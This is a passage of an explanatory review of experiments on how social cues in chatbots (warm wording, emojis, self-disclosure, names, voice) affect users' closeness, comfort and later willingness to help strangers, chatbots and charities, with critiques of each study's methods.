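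A single reply can combine these cues. The woman whose friend cancelled their holiday types, "Jess has pulled out of our trip. I don't know what to say to her." A low-presence reply might be: "Cancelled plans often cause disappointment. It may help to ask what happened before discussing the deposit." A high-presence reply could give the same advice: "Oh no, I'm so sorry 💔 You've been looking forward to Lisbon since March. A friend cancelled on me once and I sulked for a week. I'd ask Jess what happened before you mention the deposit. Will you tell me how it goes?"

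| Part of the high-presence reply | Social cue | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya" and a photograph beside the text | Name and persona | Interface and system prompt |
| Three dots for four seconds | Response timing | Interface |
| "Oh no, I'm so sorry" | Emotional wording | System prompt or fine-tuning |
| The broken heart | Emoji | System prompt or fine-tuning |
| "looking forward to Lisbon since March" | Memory | Saved notes added to the prompt |
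| "A friend cancelled on me once" | Self-disclosure, here invented | Persona in the system prompt |
| "Will you tell me how it goes?" | Interest in the user | System prompt or fine-tuning |

The anecdote about sulking is the least typical line for a chatbot. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 303 replies from three models to people seeking support on Reddit, and none contained self-disclosure. The researchers also hired people with a psychology background to answer the same posts, and 17% of their replies contained it. In a second, larger set of posts, 68% of the top-rated replies by ordinary Reddit users contained self-disclosure. A developer who wants a chatbot to talk about its own life generally has to ask for it.

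An experiment comparing the two replies to the woman could show that the cues work together, but not which cue was responsible. Experimenters often compare combinations of cues anyway, because the parts of a warm style are hard to separate. Voice is easier to isolate. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and detected no significant effects on loneliness, socialising or dependence.

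### Measuring social presence

Researchers usually use a questionnaire to test whether the cues worked. A common one is a five-item scale that the information-systems researchers David Gefen and Detmar Straub developed for websites. Reworded for a chatbot, its items include "There is a sense of human contact in the chatbot" and "There is a sense of human warmth in the chatbot". The other three cover personalness, sociability and sensitivity. Respondents rate their agreement with each item, typically from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings. Kreijns and colleagues' objection to the original presence ratings applies to these items too.

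Many chatbot experiments measure closeness instead of social presence. Kleinert and colleagues used an adapted version of the single-item Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale. Participants see nine pictures of two circles, representing themselves and their partner, that overlap to different degrees, and choose the one that fits. The scale is quick, and participants don't have to say that a machine is human. But it can't distinguish feeling close to a partner who seems present from feeling close to well-written text.

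Some reactions don't show up in people's explicit answers, so a presence scale may miss them. Lee and Hahn asked 137 Koreans how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt that Allen had the capacity to feel pain". The average for such items was 2.9 out of 7. The researchers also showed them a cartoon in which Allen received an unwanted gift and told a white lie about it, to test whether they implicitly treated Allen as having a mind. Among participants who did not implicitly treat Allen this way, sympathy from Allen made its messages seem less effective, but advice did not.

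Participants usually fill in the social presence questionnaire once, after the chat. Someone might feel that the chatbot is present after one reply and lose that feeling when it misreads a joke, but a single rating would average the two. Participants can also guess what the researchers hope to find, especially after reading several very sympathetic replies.

Behavioural measures also have problems. Kleinert and colleagues had participants play a trust game in which they could transfer real money to their partner. Almost half (47.4%) transferred the maximum, so the game could not distinguish moderate trust from strong trust, and the researchers dropped it from the analysis. They also recorded how much participants wrote, as a sign of their motivation. People who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers.

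### Warm replies, self-disclosure and closeness

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026, *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*) reports two experiments on reply style. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted by text for eight minutes about anything they liked. Background instructions made the chatbot warm and empathetic for some participants and factual for others, while a third group got the model's default style. People who talked with the warm version found it more human-like and empathic, felt closer to it, and reported a stronger sense of belonging than people in the other groups. The default version scored much like the factual one, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*.

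Some of these results do little more than confirm that the instructions worked. The researchers had told the model to be warm and human-like, so readers were likely to see it that way. The results for closeness and belonging are more informative, because a chatbot could sound warm without making people feel either.

The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the topic. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones from the Fast Friends procedure, an exercise in which two strangers answer increasingly intimate questions. Warm replies again produced more closeness. Deeper questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, and people who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, meaning that they felt it understood, validated and cared about them. People who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. Telari and her co-authors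 conclude that perceived responsiveness drives connection with chatbots, as it does between people. As in other mediation analyses, though, the link between responsiveness and closeness is only a correlation, and people who felt close to the chatbot for some other reason may also have seen it as more understanding.

Kleinert and colleagues' experiments give a further reason to doubt that responsiveness is essential. Their 492 participants, all university students in Germany, also did a text version of Fast Friends, but nothing they typed could affect their partner's answers. Some answers came from human volunteers and the rest from PaLM 2, a Google model prompted to invent six 25-year-old students. Closeness still rose by more than a point on the nine-picture scale among participants who thought they were talking to a person, and the rise was about the same for human and AI partners. Reading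 someone's answer to a question you have just answered may feel enough like a response to make you feel closer to them.

Participants felt closer to the AI characters than to the humans when the questions were intimate. Those who believed their partner was human rated closeness at 4.48 after reading the AI's answers and 3.85 after reading a person's, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. With small talk, the humans scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI's answers to the intimate questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher on this measure of self-disclosure.

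These results are decent evidence that self-disclosure increases closeness, but weak evidence that AI is better at it than people. The human answers to the intimate questions came from only six volunteers, who were told to answer each one within 90 seconds. The AI's disclosures were also fiction, and they worked best on people who thought they described a stranger's real life. A chatbot that is open about being an AI has no real personal history, such as student years, to disclose.

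### Emotional wording in augmented reality

Gupta, Saxena and Kataria studied how closeness to a chatbot might affect a user's other relationships. Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, describes their first experiment, in which 167 students imagined that they felt lonely and wanted to talk to a digital friend. Half read a scenario in which the chatbot had high emotional intelligence and used empathic language and emoticons, and half read one in which it gave generic replies. Students who read about the empathic chatbot expected better psychological wellbeing (such as mood, self-esteem and a sense of purpose) but worse social wellbeing (their connection with friends and community). Perceived closeness to the chatbot statistically accounted for both effects.

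A second experiment, with 350 students, added augmented reality. Petrova (2026) explains in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that students in the augmented-reality groups only watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them. Compared with imagined text chats, this made the emotionally intelligent chatbot seem closer and increased the expected psychological benefit, but it also further reduced students' willingness to engage with people offline.

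Petrova's headlines are much stronger than this evidence. The students only predicted how they would feel, and they didn't actually lose touch with anyone. They may well have heard that people who get attached to chatbots neglect their friends, and a vivid description of a lovable chatbot would bring the idea to mind. The prediction could still be right. The researchers also collected comments by Replika users on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot, and some of those users said they had little time or desire left for offline friendships. These comments show that this happens to some people, but not how often, or whether emotional wording is the cause.

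### Whether the support helps

People tend to prefer supportive messages written by AI to those written by humans when they don't know who wrote them. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research, which covers 23 studies according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. In the most common design, researchers collect human and AI replies to a description of someone's problem and ask other people to rate how empathic the replies are. All 19 effect sizes in the review favoured AI, and Gueorguieva and colleagues give the pooled estimate as 0.54 standard deviations, a medium effect. But because the raters in this design aren't the people with the problem, they can judge only whether a message sounds caring, not whether it would have helped.

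AI replies may do well because they follow a formula that people like. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided empathic writing into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, paraphrasing, asking questions and giving advice, and marked where each appeared. Most AI replies first paraphrased the person's situation and validated their feelings, then moved on to advice or information. A simple version of this template matched 88% to 92% of replies from the three models in their first study, compared with 61% of human replies. The models rarely asked a question. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the process to averaging many people's guesses, which removes individual mistakes. Averaging presumably also removes whatever would make a reply sound like a particular friend.

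Researchers at Manchester and Durham ran five studies with 1,233 participants to try to find out which parts of a supportive message help. The studies were published in the journal *Emotion* and summarised in the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). People and three models (ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote supportive messages for everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers did not tell participants who had written each message, though many guessed correctly. In situations involving anger or fear, AI messages seemed more supportive than human ones and left people feeling more positive. For sadness, the two worked equally well.

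Validation did not explain the AI's advantage. Adding sentences such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" to some messages and removing them from others made no difference to how helpful the messages were. Specific suggestions did help, whether a person or an AI made them, including breathing techniques, practical next steps and step-by-step ways to see the situation differently. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier report of four of the studies, identifies such suggestions as a key factor in that advantage. In *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, a project with 3,740 participants, GPT-4 also outperformed trained people at reframing bad situations.

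This is hard to reconcile with Telari's results if closeness and comfort are the same thing, but not if they have different causes. Feeling understood may make a chatbot seem like company to users, while a usable suggestion may do more to calm them. The low-presence reply gave the woman the advice without the sympathy, and might have helped her nearly as much. If so, it is slightly worrying that Gueorguieva found advice in 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies but in only 55% of the newer GPT-4o's, while both models nearly always paraphrased and validated. The real drop may be smaller, because the two models answered different sets of posts and the researchers changed how they identified the tactics.

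Sarah Walker, one of the Durham researchers, points out that a friend who suggests a walk will often come along, whereas a chatbot can only suggest it. Ratings of messages don't measure this difference.

### Fear of judgement and the AI label

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, argue that low expectations of AI can make its support more comforting. In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.4 out of 7 and AI's at 2.7. They also thought AI was less likely to judge anyone (3.8, compared with 6.2 for humans). Six experiments with 3,341 participants followed.

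In the first experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late at a bookshop job and heard a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about it to either a coworker or an AI system, then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from the AI were less afraid of being judged, and felt less anxious by 0.57 standard deviations and less stressed by 0.37. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found the same pattern when the human was a stranger from a support hotline, so the coworker's familiarity doesn't explain the difference. Both experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when probably few participants had much experience of confiding in an AI.

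The advantage shrank when people had real conversations. In the third experiment, 448 participants described a bad encounter of their own and received one reply, either from another person or from GPT-3.5. Those who wrote to the AI were again less afraid of judgement, but fear was low in both groups, at 1.4 for the AI and 1.7 for the human on a scale from 1 to 5. Mood, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups. Raveendhran and Foulk had predicted only an indirect effect on these outcomes, through reduced fear, and they found one. But someone choosing whether to confide in a person or an AI would care about the total effect, and by that measure the two were about equal.

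Raveendhran and Foulk also warn that making AI too human-like could bring back the fear of judgement. None of their experiments varied how human-like the AI was, so this is still a prediction. Guingrich and Graziano mention that people gave more socially desirable answers to a humanlike avatar, which is consistent with it. If the prediction is right, developers who add a face and a name to make users feel accompanied may also make them more guarded.

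AI support is usually less appealing when people know it comes from an AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues gave 6,282 people across nine studies AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive. Some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. In Kleinert's second experiment, the AI label reduced closeness, but closeness still rose by about a point during the exercise.

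Raveendhran and Foulk seem to have found the opposite. In two of their experiments, everyone talked with the same GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers described either as an AI or as a trained hotline worker. People who thought it was an AI were more likely to say it had shown more empathy than they expected. In the experiment that asked about effectiveness, they also rated its support as more effective.

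The difference probably arises because the studies asked different questions. Rubin and colleagues measured how empathic a reply seemed, whereas Raveendhran and Foulk asked how it compared with participants' expectations, which were low for AI. The items on effectiveness asked whether participants could "really count on this form of support" after future upsets. An app will still be available next week, but a hotline worker who answered once may not be. Participants were more confident that the AI could help with later problems. In the final experiment, where the human supporters were real, AI and human support did not differ significantly in perceived effectiveness.

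*Do people want empathy from AI?* describes experiments in which participants chose whether to receive support from a human or an AI, then read a real reply from the source they had picked. Some situations were imagined and others came from participants' own lives. The human writers included crisis responders as well as amateurs. Participants usually chose a human, but when they chose AI, they found the reply more empathic and felt more heard.

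Self-selection could explain part of this, because people who choose AI when a human is available may already think well of it. But the blind comparisons, which avoid this problem, also favour AI's wording, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may also value human empathy as a sign of future commitment, although the strangers in these experiments offered no such commitment.

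### Structured exercises and the limits of one conversation

A chatbot can also lead people through an exercise, which depends less on it seeming like a friend. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four such chatbots at Stanford in a preregistered experiment with 2,922 people. Each chatbot led a different exercise, in which users savoured a good experience, expressed gratitude to a friend or relative, reflected on what gave their lives meaning, or retold their life story as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, and reduced anxiety. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the improvement must have come from the exercises and not just from having a conversation.

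Talking to the Stanford chatbots also increased people's interest in seeing a human therapist, even among those who had never had therapy or had been unwilling to try it. Gupta's students, by contrast, expected a comforting chatbot to draw them away from people. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the students were thinking about friends and a therapist is a paid professional. The increased interest may also not lead to therapy, because many people who would like a therapist never book an appointment. Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to all emotional support from AI. For example, someone who opens an app to complain about her friend is unlikely to get a structured gratitude exercise unless she asks for one.

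A single conversation with random assignment is good evidence about what causes people's immediate feelings. Telari's participants felt closer to the chatbot because of the instructions it was given, and the Stanford participants felt better because of the exercises. It is poor evidence about how people will feel after many conversations. Raveendhran and Foulk point out that people who use AI support for a while may come to expect more empathy from it, which would remove the advantage of exceeding low expectations. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found could also lose its effect, since raters in a typical study judge a few replies, while a regular user might read the same sequence of paraphrase, validation and advice every evening for months. Memory, however, could make a chatbot more comforting over time. Recalling what a user said months ago, such as an account of a quarrel,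 is one of the social cues most likely to make a regular user feel known, but a chatbot can't do this in an eight-minute experiment with someone it has just met.

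## Experiments on helping chatbots, strangers and charities

Some experimenters ask people how a conversation felt and also give them a chance to help the chatbot, a stranger or a charity. The evidence is clearest for help given to the chatbot, which is the least important kind.

### Comforting a chatbot that makes mistakes

In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled 20 pictures together with a chatbot, for example by deciding whether an animal was a cat or an owl. A picture counted as a success only if both chose the right label. The chatbot labelled the first 12 pictures correctly and the last eight wrongly. In a scripted conversation afterwards, it apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours. Participants replied four times.

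The researchers varied three social cues independently, which produced eight versions of the chatbot. Half the versions were named Jamie and had a human silhouette, and the rest were named AI-Bot-002 and had a picture of a robot. Some expressed sadness and self-blame, while others stated the causes of the errors flatly. Some used emojis. Raters scored each of the participants' 976 replies from 1 to 9 for emotional support. A score of 1 to 3 meant the reply ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings, and 4 to 6 meant it showed limited sympathy, such as telling the chatbot not to worry. A score of 7 to 9 meant the participant openly recognised the chatbot's feelings and encouraged it or suggested a solution.

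All three cues increased emotional support. People who talked with the emotionally expressive versions averaged .48 on a logarithmic scale, compared with .35 for the flat ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. These averages correspond to roughly 3.0 and 2.2 on the original scale. Emojis produced the same difference, and a human identity produced a smaller one (.46 against .38). But an average of 3.0 is still in the range for replies that offer no support. Only the version with all three cues raised the typical reply to mild sympathy, with people averaging .64, or about 4.4. People who talked with the version without any cues averaged .24, or about 1.7.

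Ordinary conversational manners may explain some of the difference. "Don't worry" is a natural reply to someone who says she feels terrible, but an odd reply to a report about dust. People may therefore write kinder replies to a chatbot that expresses sadness, even if they don't care more about it.

Practical help was harder to influence. Participants rated their willingness to help the chatbot when it was in trouble, for instance by correcting a wrong label. Emotional expression raised the average rating from 3.76 to 4.11 out of 5, about a third of a standard deviation, but the name and the emojis made no significant difference. These ratings measured only intentions, since nobody had to correct any labels.

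Li and colleagues also tested whether empathy explained the results. They asked participants how hard they had tried to imagine the chatbot's difficulties, and how sympathetic, moved or tender they had felt. In the mediation analysis, emotional expression increased emotional support through both feeling for the chatbot (an indirect effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.69) and imagining its situation (0.27, from 0.03 to 0.51). The remaining direct effect was 0.03. A human identity increased support only through feeling for the chatbot. Emojis made people more comforting without detectably changing their empathy, perhaps because people respond to a sad face out of habit.

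This analysis is weaker because participants answered the empathy questions after writing their replies. Someone who has just sent four kind messages may well conclude that she felt sorry for the chatbot, in which case comforting it would explain the empathy she reported.

Participants' explanations are consistent with an emotional response. One participant, whose chatbot used emojis but no emotional language, wrote that "it seems cruel not to comfort it". Nine people who talked to the version with all three cues said they comforted it because it felt like a real human being. Most of those who declined to comfort the chatbot said that a program has no feelings.

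### Whether helping a chatbot benefits the helper

People often feel better after helping someone. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also holds when they help an AI. A chatbot named Chati told participants that it was developing a messaging app and asked for their help. Those who helped answered five questions about the apps they used and what they would change. A comparison group of 36 people tested the chat interface but was not asked for help.

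Loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale among helpers and by 0.16 in the comparison group. Changes in mood and self-esteem did not differ significantly between the groups. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in loneliness to helping, but helpers also spent longer in a conversation about their own habits and opinions. Being asked about oneself may reduce loneliness even when the answers are not described as help. The researchers could have tested this by giving the comparison group the same five questions as a quiz about their own messaging style.

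Helping seemed to reduce loneliness more when it was voluntary. Loneliness fell by 0.62 among people Chati told they could skip the task and by 0.32 among those it told to help. But the researchers excluded 93 people who refused, and only the first group had a real opportunity to refuse. That group therefore lost its least willing members while the other kept them, so the two were no longer alike on average. The comparison of feedback is sounder. Loneliness fell by 0.63 when Chati explained why it needed the answers and how it would use them, and by 0.32 when it only said thanks.

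Participants who chatted with the chatbot, Chati, before the task felt more connected to it than those who filled in a questionnaire instead (4.94 against 3.60 out of 7), but their wellbeing did not improve more when they helped it. The chat lasted five minutes and covered music and films, and Chati sometimes claimed to share their tastes. The study may have missed an effect of the chat on wellbeing, because the researchers first measured wellbeing after it, when any lift would already have been in the starting scores.

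Zhu and colleagues suggest designing AI that asks for help as well as giving it, particularly for older and disabled people, who may have few opportunities to help others. They also warn that invented needs could damage trust, though Chati's need was invented, since it was not really developing an app.

### Why kindness to a chatbot says little about kindness to people

Neither experiment gave participants a chance to help a person afterwards, so neither measured spillover. People who comforted Jamie might also be the ones who comfort their colleagues, but that would be evidence of their character, not of a change caused by talking to Jamie.

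Helping a friend can also be much harder than helping Chati. Li's participants were already in a paid conversation, and a kind reply took them no longer to write than a rude one. Sitting with a friend in hospital takes an afternoon and may be upsetting. Helping a friend also has consequences that helping Chati doesn't, because the friend may remember the help, return it or come to expect it.

People who are kinder to chatbots could be less kind to other people, if De Freitas is right that a needy companion chatbot can use up care that friends would otherwise get.

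A chatbot can, however, direct sympathy towards someone who would benefit from it. Li's group has since tested chatbots that played an animal, such as a horse, and described its experiences in the first person. In an experiment with 240 people, these chatbots increased participants' empathy for animals and their stated willingness to help them, especially when the animal expressed emotion. Emojis sometimes reduced empathy. The experiment is closer to a charity appeal than to spillover from emotional support, because the conversation was about the beneficiary from the start.

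### Warm chatbots compared with cold ones

*Empathetic AI Encounters* (Shi, Yin and Teng, 2025) reports six experiments that provide the most direct evidence that a warm chatbot can make its users kinder to other people. In one, participants interacted with an AI in real time, and another measured behaviour through choices that had real consequences. People were more inclined to donate, donated more and were more willing to volunteer after interacting with a high-empathy AI than with a low-empathy one. Giving the AI a human name and icon strengthened the effect.

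Shi and colleagues explain this as learning by observation. In their account, an empathic AI seems more human, which makes users more open to its example. Users then feel more empathy themselves and become more generous. The result for the name and icon also fits Guingrich and Graziano's carry-over theory, under which good habits should spread more readily from a chatbot that seems to have a mind.

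The comparison between high and low empathy does not show which chatbot changed people's behaviour. A cold chatbot might well make people less generous for a while, for example by answering a man whose dog has died with facts about pet cremation. A warm chatbot would then appear to increase giving even if it had no effect. Researchers would need to compare it with a neutral conversation, or none, to show whether warmth raises generosity above its usual level.

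Mood could also produce this pattern, as it may have in Tai's teddy bear experiment. A sympathetic reply could cheer users up and make them more generous without their learning anything from the chatbot's example. The difference hardly matters to a charity, but it matters to regular users because a better mood may fade by the next day, while a learned habit could last.

### Staffless shops and robot receptionists

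Sharon Ng, Xiaoyan Liu and Chi Hoang found that customers were less willing to donate, volunteer or otherwise help after dealing with automated services than with human staff, according to *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026), a summary from Ng's university, NTU in Singapore. Most people in the team's pilot survey didn't expect this effect, with 76% of the 79 respondents saying the type of shop would make no difference to their willingness to give.

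The team ran nine experiments. Some also tested ways to remove the effect, and for those the table shows the groups that did not receive the remedy.

| Setting | People in the experiment | Measure of helping | After AI | After human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined grocery shop, US | 390 | Words in an optional letter to orphans | 28.7 | 32.5 |
| Real campus shops, customers' own choice | 131 | Volunteer hours pledged per month | 1.60 | 2.79 |
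| Talk by a hotel receptionist, robot or human | 192 | Share choosing a longer, more helpful survey | 44.9% | 60.6% |
| Imagined grocery shop, UK | 246 | Willingness to buy a £1 charity flower (1–9) | 4.75 | 5.77 |
| Imagined restaurant, US | 300 | Willingness to volunteer (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.53 |
| Imagined solo shopping, China | 593 | Willingness to volunteer (1–9) | 7.08 | 7.69 |
| Real campus shops, random assignment | 308 | Volunteer hours pledged per month | 0.28 | 0.48 |
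| Imagined grocery shop, UK | 451 | Amount people said they would donate, out of £10 | £1.88 | £3.05 |
| Imagined grocery shop, China | 591 | Willingness to donate (1–9) | 6.79 | 7.39 |

All nine differences are in the same direction, which is fairly persuasive, but some are much weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. The team analysed letter length and volunteer hours with Poisson regression, which assumes that a count's variance equals its mean. Letters averaging about 30 words should then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 words, but the actual standard deviations were 35 to 45. When counts vary this much more than the method assumes, it makes differences look far more certain than they are. Assuming three equal groups, the 3.8-word gap between the AI and human conditions has a standard error of about 5 words, so it could easily be due to chance.

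The same problem affects the experiment most relevant to everyday life, in which students actually shopped in a randomly assigned store. The time they pledged to volunteer differed by 0.20 hours between the stores, with a standard error of roughly 0.19. The other experiment with the same two campus shops found a clearer gap of 1.19 hours, but those customers had chosen where to shop. People in a hurry may prefer a shop without a cashier and also have less time to volunteer.

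The five experiments that measured stated willingness in imagined shops and restaurants found differences of about 0.35 to 0.45 standard deviations and do not have this problem. Their weakness is that participants read a description of the place and imagined being there. Reading that a shop has no staff draws attention to their absence, which a real customer buying milk might barely notice.

The hotel experiment comes closest to a conversation with a chatbot. Students attended a talk by Edgar, a receptionist who was either a man or a humanoid robot with a male voice. Edgar then asked them to take a five-minute or fifteen-minute survey, explaining that the longer one would help the hotel more. Fewer students chose the longer survey when Edgar was a robot. Their choice partly measures willingness to help Edgar's employer at Edgar's request, so it doesn't show that the robot made students less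 kind to anyone else. In another hotel study, though, people who met human staff donated more than those who met a robot or an automated check-in system, and donations did not differ between the two kinds of AI.

Ng and her co-authors attribute the effect to social connectedness, the feeling of being bound to other people and to society. This differs from social presence, because someone could feel that a chatbot is with her and still feel cut off from people. In the experiment with the charity flower, average connectedness was 2.83 out of 7 after the AI shop and 4.64 after the staffed one. This difference statistically accounted for the lower willingness to help after the AI shop. Participants also found the AI shop more threatening, but threat did not explain the difference in willingness to help.

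The restaurant experiment tested connectedness more directly by changing it. Before reading about the restaurant, participants unscrambled sentences about relying either on others or on themselves. Reading about robot rather than human staff reduced willingness to volunteer after the self-reliance sentences, but not after the sentences about relying on others, where the averages were 3.49 for robots and 3.32 for human staff. Randomly assigning the sentences makes this better evidence than a mediation analysis, but the key test only just reached significance.

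Imagining the shopping trip with family also removed the effect. So did describing the technology as a benefit to customers, although the evidence for this from real shops relies on the same doubtful test. The effect therefore seems to depend on what people think the machine has replaced and whether they still have company.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Shi and colleagues' finding that a warm chatbot increases giving and Ng and her co-authors' finding that replacing a person with AI reduces it can both be true. Suppose people give an average of £3.00 to charity after talking with a person, £2.50 after a warm chatbot and £1.90 after a cold one. The warm chatbot would increase giving by 60p compared with the cold one, but people would still give less than after talking with a person.

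The relevant comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. A developer deciding how a chatbot should talk needs to compare warm and cold versions. A hotel thinking of replacing its receptionist needs to compare the chatbot with a person. For someone with nobody awake to talk to at two in the morning, the useful comparison is with no conversation at all. If people who have talked to nobody give £2.20, then the warm chatbot in this example increases giving and the cold one reduces it.

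*Can AI Friends Promote Human Prosocial Behavior?* (Wu, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, made something like this third comparison. Participants toured a virtual exhibition about stray animals alone, with a real person, or with an AI companion shaped like either an animal or a human. Those with an AI companion were more willing to donate to stray animals than those who went alone. The animal-shaped companion tended to do better than the human-shaped one, which made some visitors uneasy or worried about being judged. The sample was small, and the companion may simply have made people pay more attention to an exhibition that already encouraged sympathy.

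Findings on whether human likeness helps are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues found that a human name and icon strengthened the benefit of an empathic AI, but in the hotel studies a humanoid body did not narrow the gap between AI and human staff. The most likely explanation is that appearance matters only when the machine also behaves warmly. Edgar described hotel facilities, which gave students little empathy to imitate. Li's results also fit this explanation, since emotional language increased empathy for the chatbot much more than a human name and picture did.

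AI service may do particular harm where customers expect warmth. *Artificial intelligence service reduces customer citizenship behavior for warm brands* (Guan and Chen, 2023) describes two experiments, with 140 and 200 people, in which AI service reduced customer citizenship behaviour, meaning voluntary acts such as helping other customers or recommending the firm. The effect concerned brands known for warmth rather than competence. If the same applies to emotional support, people should mind the absence of a person more in a conversation about grief than at a supermarket till. But an emotional-support chatbot responds to what its user says, which a staffless shop doesn't, so evidence from shops is a rough guide at best.

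An experiment that could settle the matter would randomly assign people to talk about the same kind of problem with a person, a warm chatbot or a cold one, or to do something quiet alone. Everyone would then get the same opportunity to help a stranger. The experimenters would have to keep the human listener about as warm as the warm chatbot, because people who talked to a bored listener might help less than those who talked to either chatbot.

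### Voice, guilt and social norms

Talking aloud to a machine may make people behave better for reasons unrelated to empathy. *The role of voice-enabled smart devices* (2026) reports four studies in which voice-enabled devices increased prosocial shopping, such as choosing altruistic brands or donating at the checkout. The proposed explanation is that a device people talk to seems social, which brings social norms to mind. A shopper would then give because she is reminded that giving is the decent thing to do, as she might be if an acquaintance were standing next to her.

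Guilt may be involved too. In *How AI modality shapes tourists' prosocial behaviors* (2026), voice-based AI led tourists to anticipate more guilt and respond more prosocially than text-based AI did. The difference appeared only when the AI had a human-like conversational style. Prompting text users to focus on themselves raised their anticipated guilt and prosocial responses to about the same level as voice users.

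Both results support the idea that a machine can affect people a little as an audience does. That could be a drawback for an emotional-support chatbot, because a voice that makes users generous by making them feel guilty might also bring back the fear of judgement that Raveendhran and Foulk found to be lower with AI.

### Chatbots that ask for donations

*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that students were no more willing to donate to a charity's chatbot when it had a name and a personality, although it cites earlier work in which a named chatbot raised more money. Seventy-six students talked to a chatbot on a mock-up of an animal charity's website, while a researcher in another room typed its replies from a script. Some talked to Benji, which had a robot avatar and claimed to have worked for the charity for two years, and others talked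 to a chatbot with no name or history. Benji seemed more human, but students had less favourable attitudes to it. They preferred a plain chatbot that argued from statistics.

Participants were entering a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of the prize they would donate. About 82% offered all of it, so the experiment could hardly have found that Benji increased donations compared with the plain chatbot. People also give money away easily when they have not yet won it. The negative attitudes are more informative and suggest that a made-up employment history can put people off.

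AI-written appeals can raise money without any social presence. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans short social media posts from six charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. People with academic training in behavioural science wrote the other half in the first experiment (658 participants), and paid members of the public did so in the second (642 participants). The AI's posts raised slightly more in both experiments. The researchers did not tell participants who had written each post, so the advantage must have come from the words, and participants presumably did not feel that a chatbot was present.

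When people do know that a fundraiser is an AI, it may matter whether it tells a story in the first or third person. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) reports three experiments on donation intentions, in which first-person stories worked better from AI fundraisers and third-person stories worked better from humans. Empathic concern explained the pattern, which disappeared when the identity of the person needing help was unclear. In all of these studies the chatbot or post asks for money, so they test persuasion. Testing whether emotional support affects later giving would require measuring giving after a conversation that never mentioned it.

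### A trial that measures minutes of help

Che, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Spillover of Empathy*, registered a trial that tests this directly. They planned to assign 450 to 600 people at random, in equal numbers, to one of three ten-minute text conversations with a chatbot:

- a conversation about a neutral topic
- a conversation about a recent personal experience, with a high-empathy chatbot
- a conversation about the same kind of experience, with a low-empathy chatbot

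If the high-empathy group helps more than the low-empathy group, the group that had a neutral conversation can suggest whether high empathy increased helping or low empathy reduced it. Comparing only warm and cold AI can't show this, which is its main weakness. The neutral group is an imperfect baseline because its members don't discuss a personal experience, and recalling a bad week could itself affect how people treat others. Comparing the high- and low-empathy groups isolates empathy better, since both discuss the same kind of experience.

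After the conversation, participants state the longest time, from 0 to 15 minutes, that they would spend on a writing task to help another participant. If this task is selected, a computer may then draw a random time in the same range. A participant helps for the time drawn if it is no longer than her stated maximum, and otherwise doesn't help. For example, a woman who states 8 minutes helps for 5 minutes if the computer draws 5, but doesn't help if it draws 11.

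The procedure adapts the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists use to measure what people are actually willing to pay for something. A participant does best by bidding honestly, because her bid determines which draws she accepts but not how long an accepted task lasts. If she is willing to help for up to 8 minutes but bids 12 to look generous, a draw of 10 commits her to more than she wanted. If she bids 4, a draw of 6 prevents her from giving help she was willing to give.

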